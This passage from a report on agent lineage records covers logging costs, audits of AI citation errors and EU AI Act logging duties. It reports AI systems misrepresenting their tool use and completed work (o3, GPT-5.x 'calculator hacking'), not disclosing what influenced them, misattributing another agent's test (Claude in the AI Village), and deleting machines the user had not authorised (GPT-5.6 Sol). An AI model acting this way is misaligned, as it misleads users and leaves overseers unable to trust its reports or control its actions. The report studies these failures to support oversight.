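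Eleven leading models reported whether the suggestion had influenced them with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Nine of them reported the influence in only 1–31% of the cases where the suggestion had affected them. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported an influence in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues took four open models' own answers, corrected only the line that named what each answer relied on, and trained the models on the corrected answers. This raised balanced accuracy considerably, to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not work, because the acknowledgment didn't carry over to the final answer. Training only on users' suggestions made the models worse at crediting other kinds of information, so an agent would need training examples that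 include files and tool results.

*TRACER* provides labelled records that link each sentence of an answer to a tool result. It also trains the model to declare its sources. A checker tests each record's format, tool call, quoted evidence and declared relation to the sentence. During training, any failed check reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero. The trained model answered 78.2% of test questions correctly and made 30% fewer tool calls than a version trained only to use tools, which answered 70.9% correctly.

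The researchers filtered the training data with a form of ablation. They removed each piece of cited evidence and discarded the example if neither the answer nor its record changed. The filter mattered because the model that wrote the examples had already seen the correct answers, so it could easily have added citations afterwards. But passing the four checks doesn't show that the trained model used the evidence it cites. In the opening example, a sentence that quotes slide 3 would pass even if the model had taken 46.9 from memory. The researchers acknowledge this limit and describe the records as a "verifiable external dependency structure", not a full explanation of the model's internal computation.

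### Rerunning the model or reading the record

Checking a record to see whether the agent opened a file requires no further model calls, while ablation requires at least one. If an agent has 20 files in its context, altering the requested file takes one extra run, and removing each file in turn takes 20. Applying Zhou and colleagues' removal test to every file, with four repeats each, would take 80 runs.

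Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 calls, or roughly one cent each, but those prompts contained only a question and at most a few sentences, whereas an agent's context may contain whole documents. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers faster ways to approximate the effect of removing passages one at a time. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), methods that look inside the model are expensive, need access to all the model's parameters, and can give contradictory results if applied to only some of them.

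A complete record is also more reliable than an ablation for the narrower question of whether the agent read the file, because an ablation result is an estimate that depends on the false value, the other files and the model's memory. People who read the altered passages and the answers agreed with Abbas and colleagues' labels in only 77–82% of cases.

It therefore makes sense to check every run's record and reserve ablation for important answers or a random sample. Ablation also relies on the record, because a fair rerun needs the same model version and settings and the exact text the model received, not just a hash of that text.

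An ordinary revision to a source can sometimes reveal whether the agent used it, without a separate experiment. For example, every slide in the updated presentation now gives 45.1 million. If the agent read that version, according to the record, and still reports 46.9 million, the figure must have come from somewhere else.

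## Measured costs of keeping lineage records

Writing a lineage record takes too little time for an agent's user to notice. The larger costs come later, from storing the text the agent read, running a model to check the answer, or paying people to investigate alarms.

### Time to write and check a record

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) quotes figures of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each hash-chained event. These come from the Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues tested on synthetic events. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing the value to publish, which an operator can do in the background.

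Other recorders are similarly fast. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports 22.42 microseconds per event, which is 93 times as long as adding an item to an ordinary list in memory. At that rate, a single processor core could record about 44,600 events a second. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that tracks the lineage of an agent's stored memories, and reports that checking a signed record took 82 microseconds, nearly all of it for the signature.

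Checks that call a language model are thousands of times slower than checks that apply fixed rules. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) measured both kinds in one system, which first applies fixed rules to a provenance graph and calls a model only for the remaining cases. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counted the model calls and tokens (the units of text that models process and companies bill for) used by a check with several model-based stages.

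| Operation | Cost | Test conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an event, with chaining and anchoring | 47.6 µs median; 512 bytes | 10,000 synthetic events, 30 runs, one Apple computer | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Write a hash-chained event | 22.42 µs | 10,000 events, one 2.8 GHz core | Nakrani |
| Write a hash-chained event | 12.5–81.6 µs median, by type; 524 bytes on average | 20,000 events of eight types | Shah and Kathrotia |
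| Check one signed record | 82 µs median | 200 samples, one core | *MemLineage* |
| Verify a chain of 100,000 events | 1.21 s | one 2.8 GHz core | Nakrani |
| Write, check and replay a receipt | 0.19 + 0.47 + 1.31 = 1.97 ms; 1,876 bytes | average per run of EC-Agent | Hu and colleagues |
| Apply fixed rules to a provenance graph | under 10 ms | per run, with two actions on average | *Agent-Sentry* |
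| Check an answer against its receipts | about 12 ms | 1,800 constructed answers | Basu |
| Fetch cited pages again | 200–500 ms | needs a network connection | Basu |
| Ask a model whether a passage supports a claim | 0.73 s; 294 tokens | 384 pairs of claims and passages | Hu and colleagues |
| Ask a model to judge an action | 1.2 s | 35-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors | *Agent-Sentry* |
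| Check a case in several model-based stages | 3.6 calls; 3,979 input and 1,761 output tokens | average across several models | *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* |
| Supervise a run with a second model | 6.4 extra calls | agents took 11 steps on average | Kaynar and colleagues |
| Rerun the whole task | 16.88 s | average per run of EC-Agent | Hu and colleagues |

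The rows come from different machines and workloads, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between fixed rules and model calls is far too large to be due to hardware. Recording 1,000 events at 48 microseconds each takes about 0.05 seconds, less than a single typical model call.

An operator can avoid most of the delay from model checks by using them sparingly. Agent-Sentry would add 2.4 seconds to an average run if a model judged every action. It sends only 3.1% of actions to the model, which reduces the average delay to 0.073 seconds. A model check can also miss more unsupported claims than a faster check. In the test of whether passages supported claims, Hu and colleagues found that their rule for comparing numbers, names and dates took 0.23 milliseconds and wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, while the model judge wrongly accepted 12.0%.

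Some alternatives to receipts take much more time or money. Basu compares receipts with asking the model the same question twice and looking for differences, which added 3 to 5 seconds and about three cents per request. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer without anyone repeating the computation, but they take minutes per query. They also wouldn't expose a substitution, since a model can run exactly as specified and still name the wrong source.

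Anchoring, which means publishing a value for each batch of events, adds a separate cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that with batches of 100, it costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates combine measured computing work with assumed fees. The cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of events in each. On the cheaper network, a company with a billion events a day would pay about $23,000 a day with batches of 100, but about $2.30 a day with batches of a million, which would still publish an anchor about every minute and a half.

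### Overheads in earlier provenance systems

Keeping overhead low was much harder in older provenance systems. Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues (2006) built a file store that automatically records the ancestry of every file, and described its overhead as reasonable in *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems*. The first version of Hasan and colleagues' secure provenance chain, which recorded only writes, slowed typical workloads by 1–13%. Databases can avoid the slowdown by reconstructing a query's lineage afterwards.

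The relative overhead of a lineage record depends on how long the recorded operation takes. If a file operation takes 10 microseconds, an entry that takes 48 microseconds to record makes it take nearly six times as long. The same entry adds about 0.01% to a half-second model call.

Storage was already a concern in 2013, when Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues compressed provenance graphs by exploiting their repetition, in *Evaluation of a Hybrid Approach for Efficient Provenance Storage*. Agent logs are even more repetitive, because the model's input at each step includes the earlier conversation again.

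### How much storage the records need

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times a day, with 1,000 events per run. At 512 bytes per event, the hashes and labels take up

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 512 bytes ≈ 0.5 terabytes a day.

If the recorder also keeps what each tool returned, at an assumed 50 kilobytes per event, the content takes up

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 50,000 bytes = 50 terabytes a day.

Over a year, that is about 190 terabytes of hashes and labels or 18,000 terabytes of content.

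The 50-kilobyte assumption implies 50 megabytes per run, which is plausible for a heavy user. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) examined a supply-chain quoting system that accumulated about 56 gigabytes over roughly 1,000 rounds of work, or 56 megabytes per round. But the median task left only 715 kilobytes, though one in ten left more than 81 megabytes. If every run were like the median task, the company would need about 0.7 terabytes a day. These totals include checkpoints and debugging logs that a lineage record may not need.

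Much of the difference comes from how the software saves its data. Yu and colleagues gave the same tasks to agents built with eight frameworks, or software libraries for building agents. Six saved enough to reconstruct the conversation the model had seen at each step, using between 0.33 and 5.10 megabytes per task. A seventh used 0.32 megabytes, nearly as much as the smallest complete record, but didn't separate one model call from another, which made its files much less useful to a checker. The eighth saved nothing by default.

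The frameworks that use the most storage save the entire conversation again after every step. In one test, an agent read a 2-kilobyte status file 200 times, or 400 kilobytes of text. Saving the full history after each reading means storing 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 copies of the file, or about 40 megabytes, not counting the rest of the conversation. One framework, LangGraph, stored 323 megabytes.

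Storing each block of text once and replacing repeats with the block's hash avoids most of this waste. When Yu and colleagues did this and also compressed the blocks, storage fell by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7, and every file passed their restoration tests. The same savings would reduce 50 terabytes to between 1.5 and 10, but only if the content were as repetitive as in their tests.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen take more storage to record. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, compared with half a megabyte for a thousand text records. A recorder can't retake an old screenshot once the screen has changed.

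### What a hash cannot recover

Keeping only the hashes would save 99% of the storage in the example above, but the text can't be recovered from a hash. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, while a 50-kilobyte page has 400,000, so on average 2<sup>399,744</sup> possible pages of that size share each hash. Finding two pages with the same hash is infeasible in practice, so a match is strong evidence that a copy is genuine. The checker still needs a copy to test.

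If the agent had found the 48.2 million on a web page that has since disappeared, instead of in `Q4_notes.txt`, the substitution would still be detectable, because the record shows that the agent failed to open the presentation and read something else. But nobody could check whether the page gave that figure, or whether a note beside it marked it as provisional. The hash would be the same whether the agent copied the figure correctly or misread it.

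Very short texts are an exception. If the recorder hashed only the revenue figure, anyone with the hash could recover the figure by hashing every value from 0.0 to 99.9 million in steps of 0.1 million, which takes at most 1,000 attempts. This is little help to a checker, who usually needs a whole page, but it is a serious privacy problem.

A public web archive may have a copy of the missing page, but its hash will often differ from the stored one. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues loaded 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days and hashed everything on each page, including images and style sheets. They got more than one hash for 88.45% of the pages. Archives add banners and rewrite links, and scripts on a page can behave differently each time it loads, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone changed the text.

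If only the text that the model received were hashed, changes in images and styling wouldn't affect the hash, but banners or other added words still would. The archive may also be unavailable. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) reports that during the same 14-month project, the researchers sometimes couldn't reach any of their sample pages at particular archives. An operator who expects to need the text later has to keep a copy.

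### Connecting tools and investigating alarms

None of these studies measured how many hours it takes to connect a company's tools to a recorder. The software can be small. The Flight Recorder prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. But Basu's receipts need an adapter for each tool to define which facts to extract from its output. An adapter might extract senders and subjects from an e-mail search, or prices and dates from a finance tool. Someone has to write these adapters and update them when the tools change.

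Shah and Kathrotia suggest adopting their system in four steps. The first records tool calls and the permissions behind them, the second labels the sources of text entering the model's context, the third covers summaries and other rewrites of that text, and the fourth covers recovery after an error. For simple source substitution, the first two steps provide most of what a checker needs. The later steps matter in long sessions, where a summary may include the number 48.2 million but omit the name of its source file.

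Staff time could easily cost more than the computing. If 2% of answers were faulty, 10,000 answers a day would produce 574 alarms at Basu's detection and false alarm rates. At an assumed five minutes each, investigating them would take about 48 hours of work a day, which would require six people working eight-hour shifts. At a million answers a day, the company would need about 600 people. Cutting the false alarm rate from 4% to 0.4% would reduce that to about 230 people.

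Good records can shorten each investigation. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for one safety check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured record returned only the relevant one. At five minutes an entry, reading all 79 would take more than six hours. The researchers designed both the incident and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

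A computer can find the chain of evidence quickly. In Nakrani's test, retrieving the whole ancestry of the last event in a 100,000-event chain took about 0.11 seconds. A person still has to read the evidence and decide whether it supports the answer.

### Personal data, confidential data and copyright

Any log that stores content will contain copies of the e-mails, contracts or medical files an agent reads. Hu and colleagues recommend keeping only the passage needed for an audit, restricting access to full traces, and limiting how long documents with personal or confidential information are kept. However, the shortest passage may omit necessary context. If the recorder keeps "revenue was 48.2 million" but drops the next line, "figures not yet verified", a reviewer can't see that the agent ignored a warning.

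Replacing content with hashes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If two customers' logs contain the same hash, anyone who can see both logs knows that the customers hold the same document. An outsider can also guess a short value, such as a salary or a date of birth, hash the guess and compare it with the log, as with the revenue figure. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, so that only someone with the secret key can test guesses. An outside auditor would then need the key too, or would have to trust whoever holds it.

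Storing each text only once complicates deletion. If two customers' runs used the same document, deleting one customer's reference leaves the shared copy in place, and deleting the copy breaks the other customer's record. Yu and colleagues advise keeping a separate store for each customer and counting how many records still use each block, so that the software can delete a block when its count reaches zero. Separate stores save less space than a shared one.

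Copyright can also limit what an operator keeps or shares. When preparing their research data for release, Hu and colleagues include a document's text only if its licence permits redistribution. Otherwise, they supply identifiers, hashes and a program that rebuilds the data from a lawful copy. A company that shows stored pages to an auditor could follow the same rule, but rebuilding fails if the publisher has withdrawn the page. Whether the company may keep a private copy for that purpose depends on the licence and the country.

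### Who pays

The operator usually pays for the recorder, the storage and the model checks, while much of the benefit goes to users and outside auditors. The records may also embarrass the operator, which gives it another reason to spend less on them. Nakrani argues that organisations adopt this kind of software only when it is trivial to add to their existing systems, and therefore designed AuditWeave to need no other software libraries.

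When evidence comes from outside the operator, the parties that produce it take on some of the cost. A service that signs receipts has to run the signing software and protect its keys, and publishers would have similar costs if they signed their documents.

Someone must also pay for checking the published anchors. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, that operators deposit money that anyone can claim by proving fraud. This reward might attract people to look for altered logs, but it would do less to expose omissions, which are much harder to prove.

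### Selective disclosure and its limits

The Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so an operator can show an auditor only the relevant events. It derives a key for each batch from a master secret, then derives the event keys from the batch key. Someone with an event key can't use it to work out the other keys. But a court could order the operator to hand over the batch key, which opens every event in the batch.

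The same design complicates deletion. Destroying one event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because the software can regenerate the event key. The operator has to destroy or replace the protection on the batch key and preserve access to any events it still needs. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the retention policy.

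Investigating source substitution also requires broader disclosure than many other investigations. To establish that the agent never read the presentation, an auditor has to rule out a successful read anywhere in the run. The Flight Recorder leaves each event's tool name and time unencrypted but encrypts the file name and the result, so the auditor would need the keys to every event that might have read a file. A recorder designed for this check could leave a keyed hash of the file's identity and the outcome unencrypted, but this would reveal more about each run.

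### Tiered retention and its limits

An operator can also keep some parts of the record longer than others. In the earlier example, the company could keep hashes and labels for a year, all content for 30 days, and the content of a random 1% of runs for a year.

| What the company keeps | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| Hashes and labels of all runs, one year | 187 TB |
| Content of all runs, 30 days | 1,500 TB |
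| Content of 1% of runs, one year | 183 TB |
| Total | 1,870 TB |
| For comparison: everything, one year | 18,437 TB |

This plan needs about a tenth of the storage, but it fails when somebody discovers a problem late. If an accountant questions the fourth-quarter revenue three months after the run, the text of the notes has only a 1% chance of surviving. The company could also keep the content of every run that set off an alarm, though a bad run that the checker missed would still lose its content after 30 days.

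Some content must be kept longer because later runs depend on it. If an agent saves 48.2 million to its long-term memory and uses the figure in an answer next year, that answer's lineage leads back to the notes. Shah and Kathrotia therefore say that the parts of a session that feed into an agent's memory must be kept as long as the memory itself. Legal retention periods may also require longer storage, while privacy rules may require earlier deletion, so the operator can't choose the periods on cost alone.

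## Cases and audits from deployed systems

Outside the lab, investigators usually have only the final report and the sources it cites. How much they can learn depends on what the agent did, as the invented revenue question shows.

| What the agent did | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| cited `Q4_board_summary.pptx`, a file that never existed | looking for the file |
| cited the presentation for 48.2 million, which came from the notes | opening the presentation and finding 46.9 million |
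| cited the presentation for 46.9 million, which came from notes that happened to agree | a record of what the agent opened |

A reader who opens the presentation can see that 48.2 million is wrong, but not whether the agent misread a slide, made the figure up or took it from another file. Only a record of what the agent accessed can establish a substitution. Published audits therefore measure invented and unsupported citations much better than they measure substitution.

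### Links that lead nowhere

Deep research agents are products that search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from two such agents and from eight models with ordinary web search, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Their software requested each page and looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They called a dead link stale if the archive had ever saved the page, and hallucinated if it hadn't. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "hallucinated" links may once have worked.

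The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across systems. The pooled rate was 10.7% for the deep research agents and 4.8% for the other models, but Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounts for the difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than that of most of the ordinary search models.

A stale link, one whose page once existed, may have come from a real search, so it hints at what a product opened. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale. The archive had no copy of any of the roughly 109 dead links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote links without relying on their search results. They can't confirm this without access to the companies' systems, but a log of page requests would settle the question.

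Invented links are easy to reduce. When three models could call a link checker and revise their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1% for each model. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. However, an agent that replaces a dead link after writing a claim may cite a page that had nothing to do with the claim. This would still count as a success because the test measured whether the links worked.

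### Real sources that don't support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of agents answering unsolved biomedical questions, shows that checking whether a cited source exists would miss most faulty citations. Only about 35 of 4,863 citations (0.7%) were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones didn't support the claim. One model, GLM-5.1, invented far more than the others, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it gave "based on training knowledge".

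Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited public products in August 2025. They put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems, which gave 2,727 answers. Software split each answer into statements and filled in two grids. In the first, *C*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if statement *i* cites source *j*. In the second, *S*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if a model judges that source *j* supports statement *i*. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that the second grid confirms:

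accuracy = Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub>*S*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ *C*<sub>ij</sub>.

If an answer has seven citations and four of them point to sources that support the cited statement, its citation accuracy is 4/7. The researchers also counted relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the answer cited a source for them.

| Deep research product | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support |
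|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% (40.3% in the paper's text) | 53.6% |

These figures are rough because the judge's decisions on 100 statements correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators, and the software couldn't read about 15% of the pages. The results for Copilot and Perplexity are also hard to reconcile, because a statement with an accurate citation has support by definition. They make sense only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

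The researchers had to collect the answers and source lists through a web browser because the companies' APIs omitted some of this information. Even the list on the screen shows only the sources that the product reports. An outside auditor can't tell whether an unsupported statement came from the model's memory, a page missing from the list, or a misreading of a listed page.

### Sourcing in news assistants

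In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a similar audit in which journalists checked by hand answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, the audit covered 2,709 answers in 14 languages and involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries. EBU (2025) reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The full BBC/EBU report puts the rate of serious sourcing problems at 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others.

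The sourcing figure includes missing and misleading attributions as well as false ones, so it isn't a substitution rate. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the study lists two errors closer to substitution: false claims about whether a source was available, and wrong attribution of syndicated articles. Several newspapers may publish the same agency story word for word. If an assistant reads it on one site and credits another, comparing the texts won't reveal the error, but a log of the addresses the assistant opened will.

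The assistants had improved somewhat. ASIS International reports that 51% of answers had significant problems of some kind in an earlier BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later one. The 37% must refer to a comparable subset, since the rate for the whole international study was 45%. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters were looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

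### Claims about tools

AI models also make false claims about their own actions. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. It sometimes defended the claim when questioned, and in one conversation said it had used a laptop outside ChatGPT. The trace of such a conversation would contain no call to a code tool.

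Developers can study such behaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade answers from ChatGPT conversations, and gave it the reasoning hidden from users. The rates below are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
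| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in the GPT-5.4 system card. In a post quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI attributes the behavior to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. A record of tool names alone would make it look as if the model had searched the web, since it did call the browser. The record also has to include the arguments and results, which would show a calculation and no web page.

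GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about one in 480 answers. This is far below the rates in laboratory tests with broken tools, but most conversations don't involve a broken tool. The sample also excluded conversations with file attachments, such as an employee's question about an attached presentation, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex.

### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report with examples of how companies use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined its 45 citations and found that five were accurate, 28 were altered versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that detects faulty citations, so it had an interest in finding them. But according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, the *Financial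 Times* verified the errors, and UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG removed the report (*KPMG pulls report on AI usage due to apparent hallucinations*, 2026).

GPTZero also compared the claims with the 33 sources it could identify. It labelled 12 sources as supporting the claim, seven as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. For example, KPMG wrote that the Austrian electricity company Verbund was using AI agents to manage household energy. The closest source was a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, which didn't mention AI agents. An article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN mentioned human agents, not AI agents.

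Much of this looks like source substitution, but nobody outside KPMG can confirm it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. A research tool may have opened the Verbund press release and embellished it, or it may have written the example first and attached a likely source afterwards. An access log would show whether the tool opened the press release before writing the example.

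To catch the error before publication, KPMG would have needed a record linking each claim to a quoted passage. An editor would then have seen that no passage in the press release described AI agents. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should provide such links for every key claim. KPMG's report had no such links, and seven and a half months passed before GPTZero published its findings. In that time, trade publications, a Czech newspaper and chatbots repeated material from the report.

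### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the system it uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. The department had paid Deloitte 440,000 Australian dollars for the review. According to Newsday (2025), the review cited academic papers that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors and alerted journalists. The department, DEWR, released correspondence that includes a journalist's enquiry about works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, among them a supposed 2021 book on the welfare agency Centrelink. The department replaced the review with a version dated 26 September, which DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) describes as having "a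 small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes", but did not mention AI.

Even without a lineage record, a library search would have exposed the invented papers. The quotation needed a different check, because finding the judgment wouldn't show that the judge had written those words. If Deloitte had kept the judgment's text and required quotations to match it exactly, as *TRACER* does with tool results, the false quotation would have failed. If nobody had opened the judgment, the missing text would also have been a warning.

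### A speed test credited to the wrong tester

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a clearer substitution. Agents in the AI Village, an experiment in which several AI agents work together, were e-mailing charities to promote an online tool. The charity Heifer replied that it couldn't accept their request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Claude later told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but o3, one of the other agents, had run that test.

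Heifer and the speed test were both real, so GiveDirectly had no obvious reason to doubt the message. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, could compare the e-mails with what the agents had done. A log of Claude's tool calls might not have been enough, because the result came from another agent. The record would have needed to keep o3's name attached to the test as agents passed the result on, which is what PROV's `wasAttributedTo` link is for.

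Agents can also substitute the things they act on. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes a case in which a user authorised the deletion of virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking and shut down their active processes. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI found the case in a simulated deployment based on internal traffic. A runtime that compared the machine names in each command with those in the user's request could have blocked the substitution.

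### Why substitutions go unseen

The KPMG and Deloitte reports were public, so outsiders could check their citations. Answers inside a company seldom get that much scrutiny. In the invented example, the user probably used the agent to avoid reading the presentation, and 48.2 million is within 3% of the correct figure, so it looks plausible and gives the user no reason to complain.

Expert readers miss errors much more obvious than source substitution. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero found more than 100 invented citations in papers accepted at the conference. Reviewers could have found these by searching for the cited papers, but a search would not show that an author's AI tool had cited a real paper without opening it.

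Losses at each stage soon add up. Suppose agents substitute a source in 50 of 10,000 requests, the 0.5% rate from the earlier office example. Half of the substitutions give a wrong figure, somebody checks a tenth of those against the original, and half of the people who find an error report it. The company would hear of

50 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.25 cases.

The last three proportions are assumptions, but they show why a company with one complaint shouldn't conclude that it has had only one substitution.

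Developers can miss problems too, even with access to the traces. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, although Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Astra's system card.

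A company with lineage records could estimate its own rate of undisclosed substitution by checking a random sample of runs, including those that drew no complaint. If it found five substitutions in 1,000 runs, the true rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.2%. If it found none, the rate would probably be below 0.3%, provided the records were complete and the check could recognise every substitution.

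## Legal duties and technical standards for record-keeping

A company can estimate its substitution rate only if it has kept suitable records, which the law seldom requires. The EU's AI Act will require logs from some AI systems, and the US drug regulator has had a rule on electronic audit trails since 1997, but neither rule targets source substitution. Common software standards for agents cover much of the necessary information but make recording most of it optional.

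### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. One group, listed in the Act's Annex III, includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Another is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A bank's agent that assesses loan applicants would probably be in the first group, while an office assistant that looks up quarterly revenue would normally be in neither.

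Three articles divide the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | provider | build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | provider | keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | deployer | monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

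The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use. The article contains no general list of fields to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that the provider has to work out what to record from its own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose.

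This wording can be read narrowly or broadly. Suppose the bank's agent can't open an applicant's payslip and takes the income from an old application instead. On a narrow reading, a log of the time, the model version and the decision is enough, because the article doesn't mention sources. On a broad reading, opening the wrong file counts as an event relevant for identifying a risk, because a wrong income could lead to an unfair refusal. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* supports a broad reading in general, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures arise from poor delegation or oversight. But it focuses on how people and AI interact rather than on which files an agent opens.

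The narrow reading has the better support in the text, because the legislators did name a source in one case. Article 12(3) applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people by comparing their faces or other features with a database, generally without their active participation. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system checked
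- the input data for any search that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The second item records which source the system accessed. If a police force searched last year's watchlist instead of the current one, the log should show it, provided the two lists have different names. The article doesn't require a version number or a hash, so if a list's contents changed but its name didn't, the log would identify it the same way in every entry. The article also doesn't require the log to record which list the officer had asked for.

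The third item creates another gap. If the system searched the wrong list and found nobody, the log need not contain the photograph, and without it no one could repeat the search on the right list. An outdated watchlist would cause this kind of missed match.

Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends more in its guide to record-keeping under the Act (AESIA, 2025). The guide lists the source of the input data among the usual contents of a log, along with the input itself, the output and the model version. It also recommends keeping records that unauthorised users can't alter. A provider that followed this advice would have much of what it needs to check for source substitution, but the guide isn't legally binding.

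### Retention and the postponed dates

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, set a different period. A deployer may therefore have lawfully deleted the log if an auditor questions a figure a year later.

Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs "under their control", so the record of an agent's work may be split between them. A bank that rents an agent, for example, may hold the file server's log while the provider holds the prompts and answers. These articles don't require either of them to combine the two. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to its instructions for use, but this monitoring need not include comparing an agent's answers with its log.

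The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the new dates above the original wording. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agent that a bank bought in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logging required of newer systems. Companies often replace the model inside an agent, so the number of older agents covered will depend heavily on whether that counts as a significant change in design.

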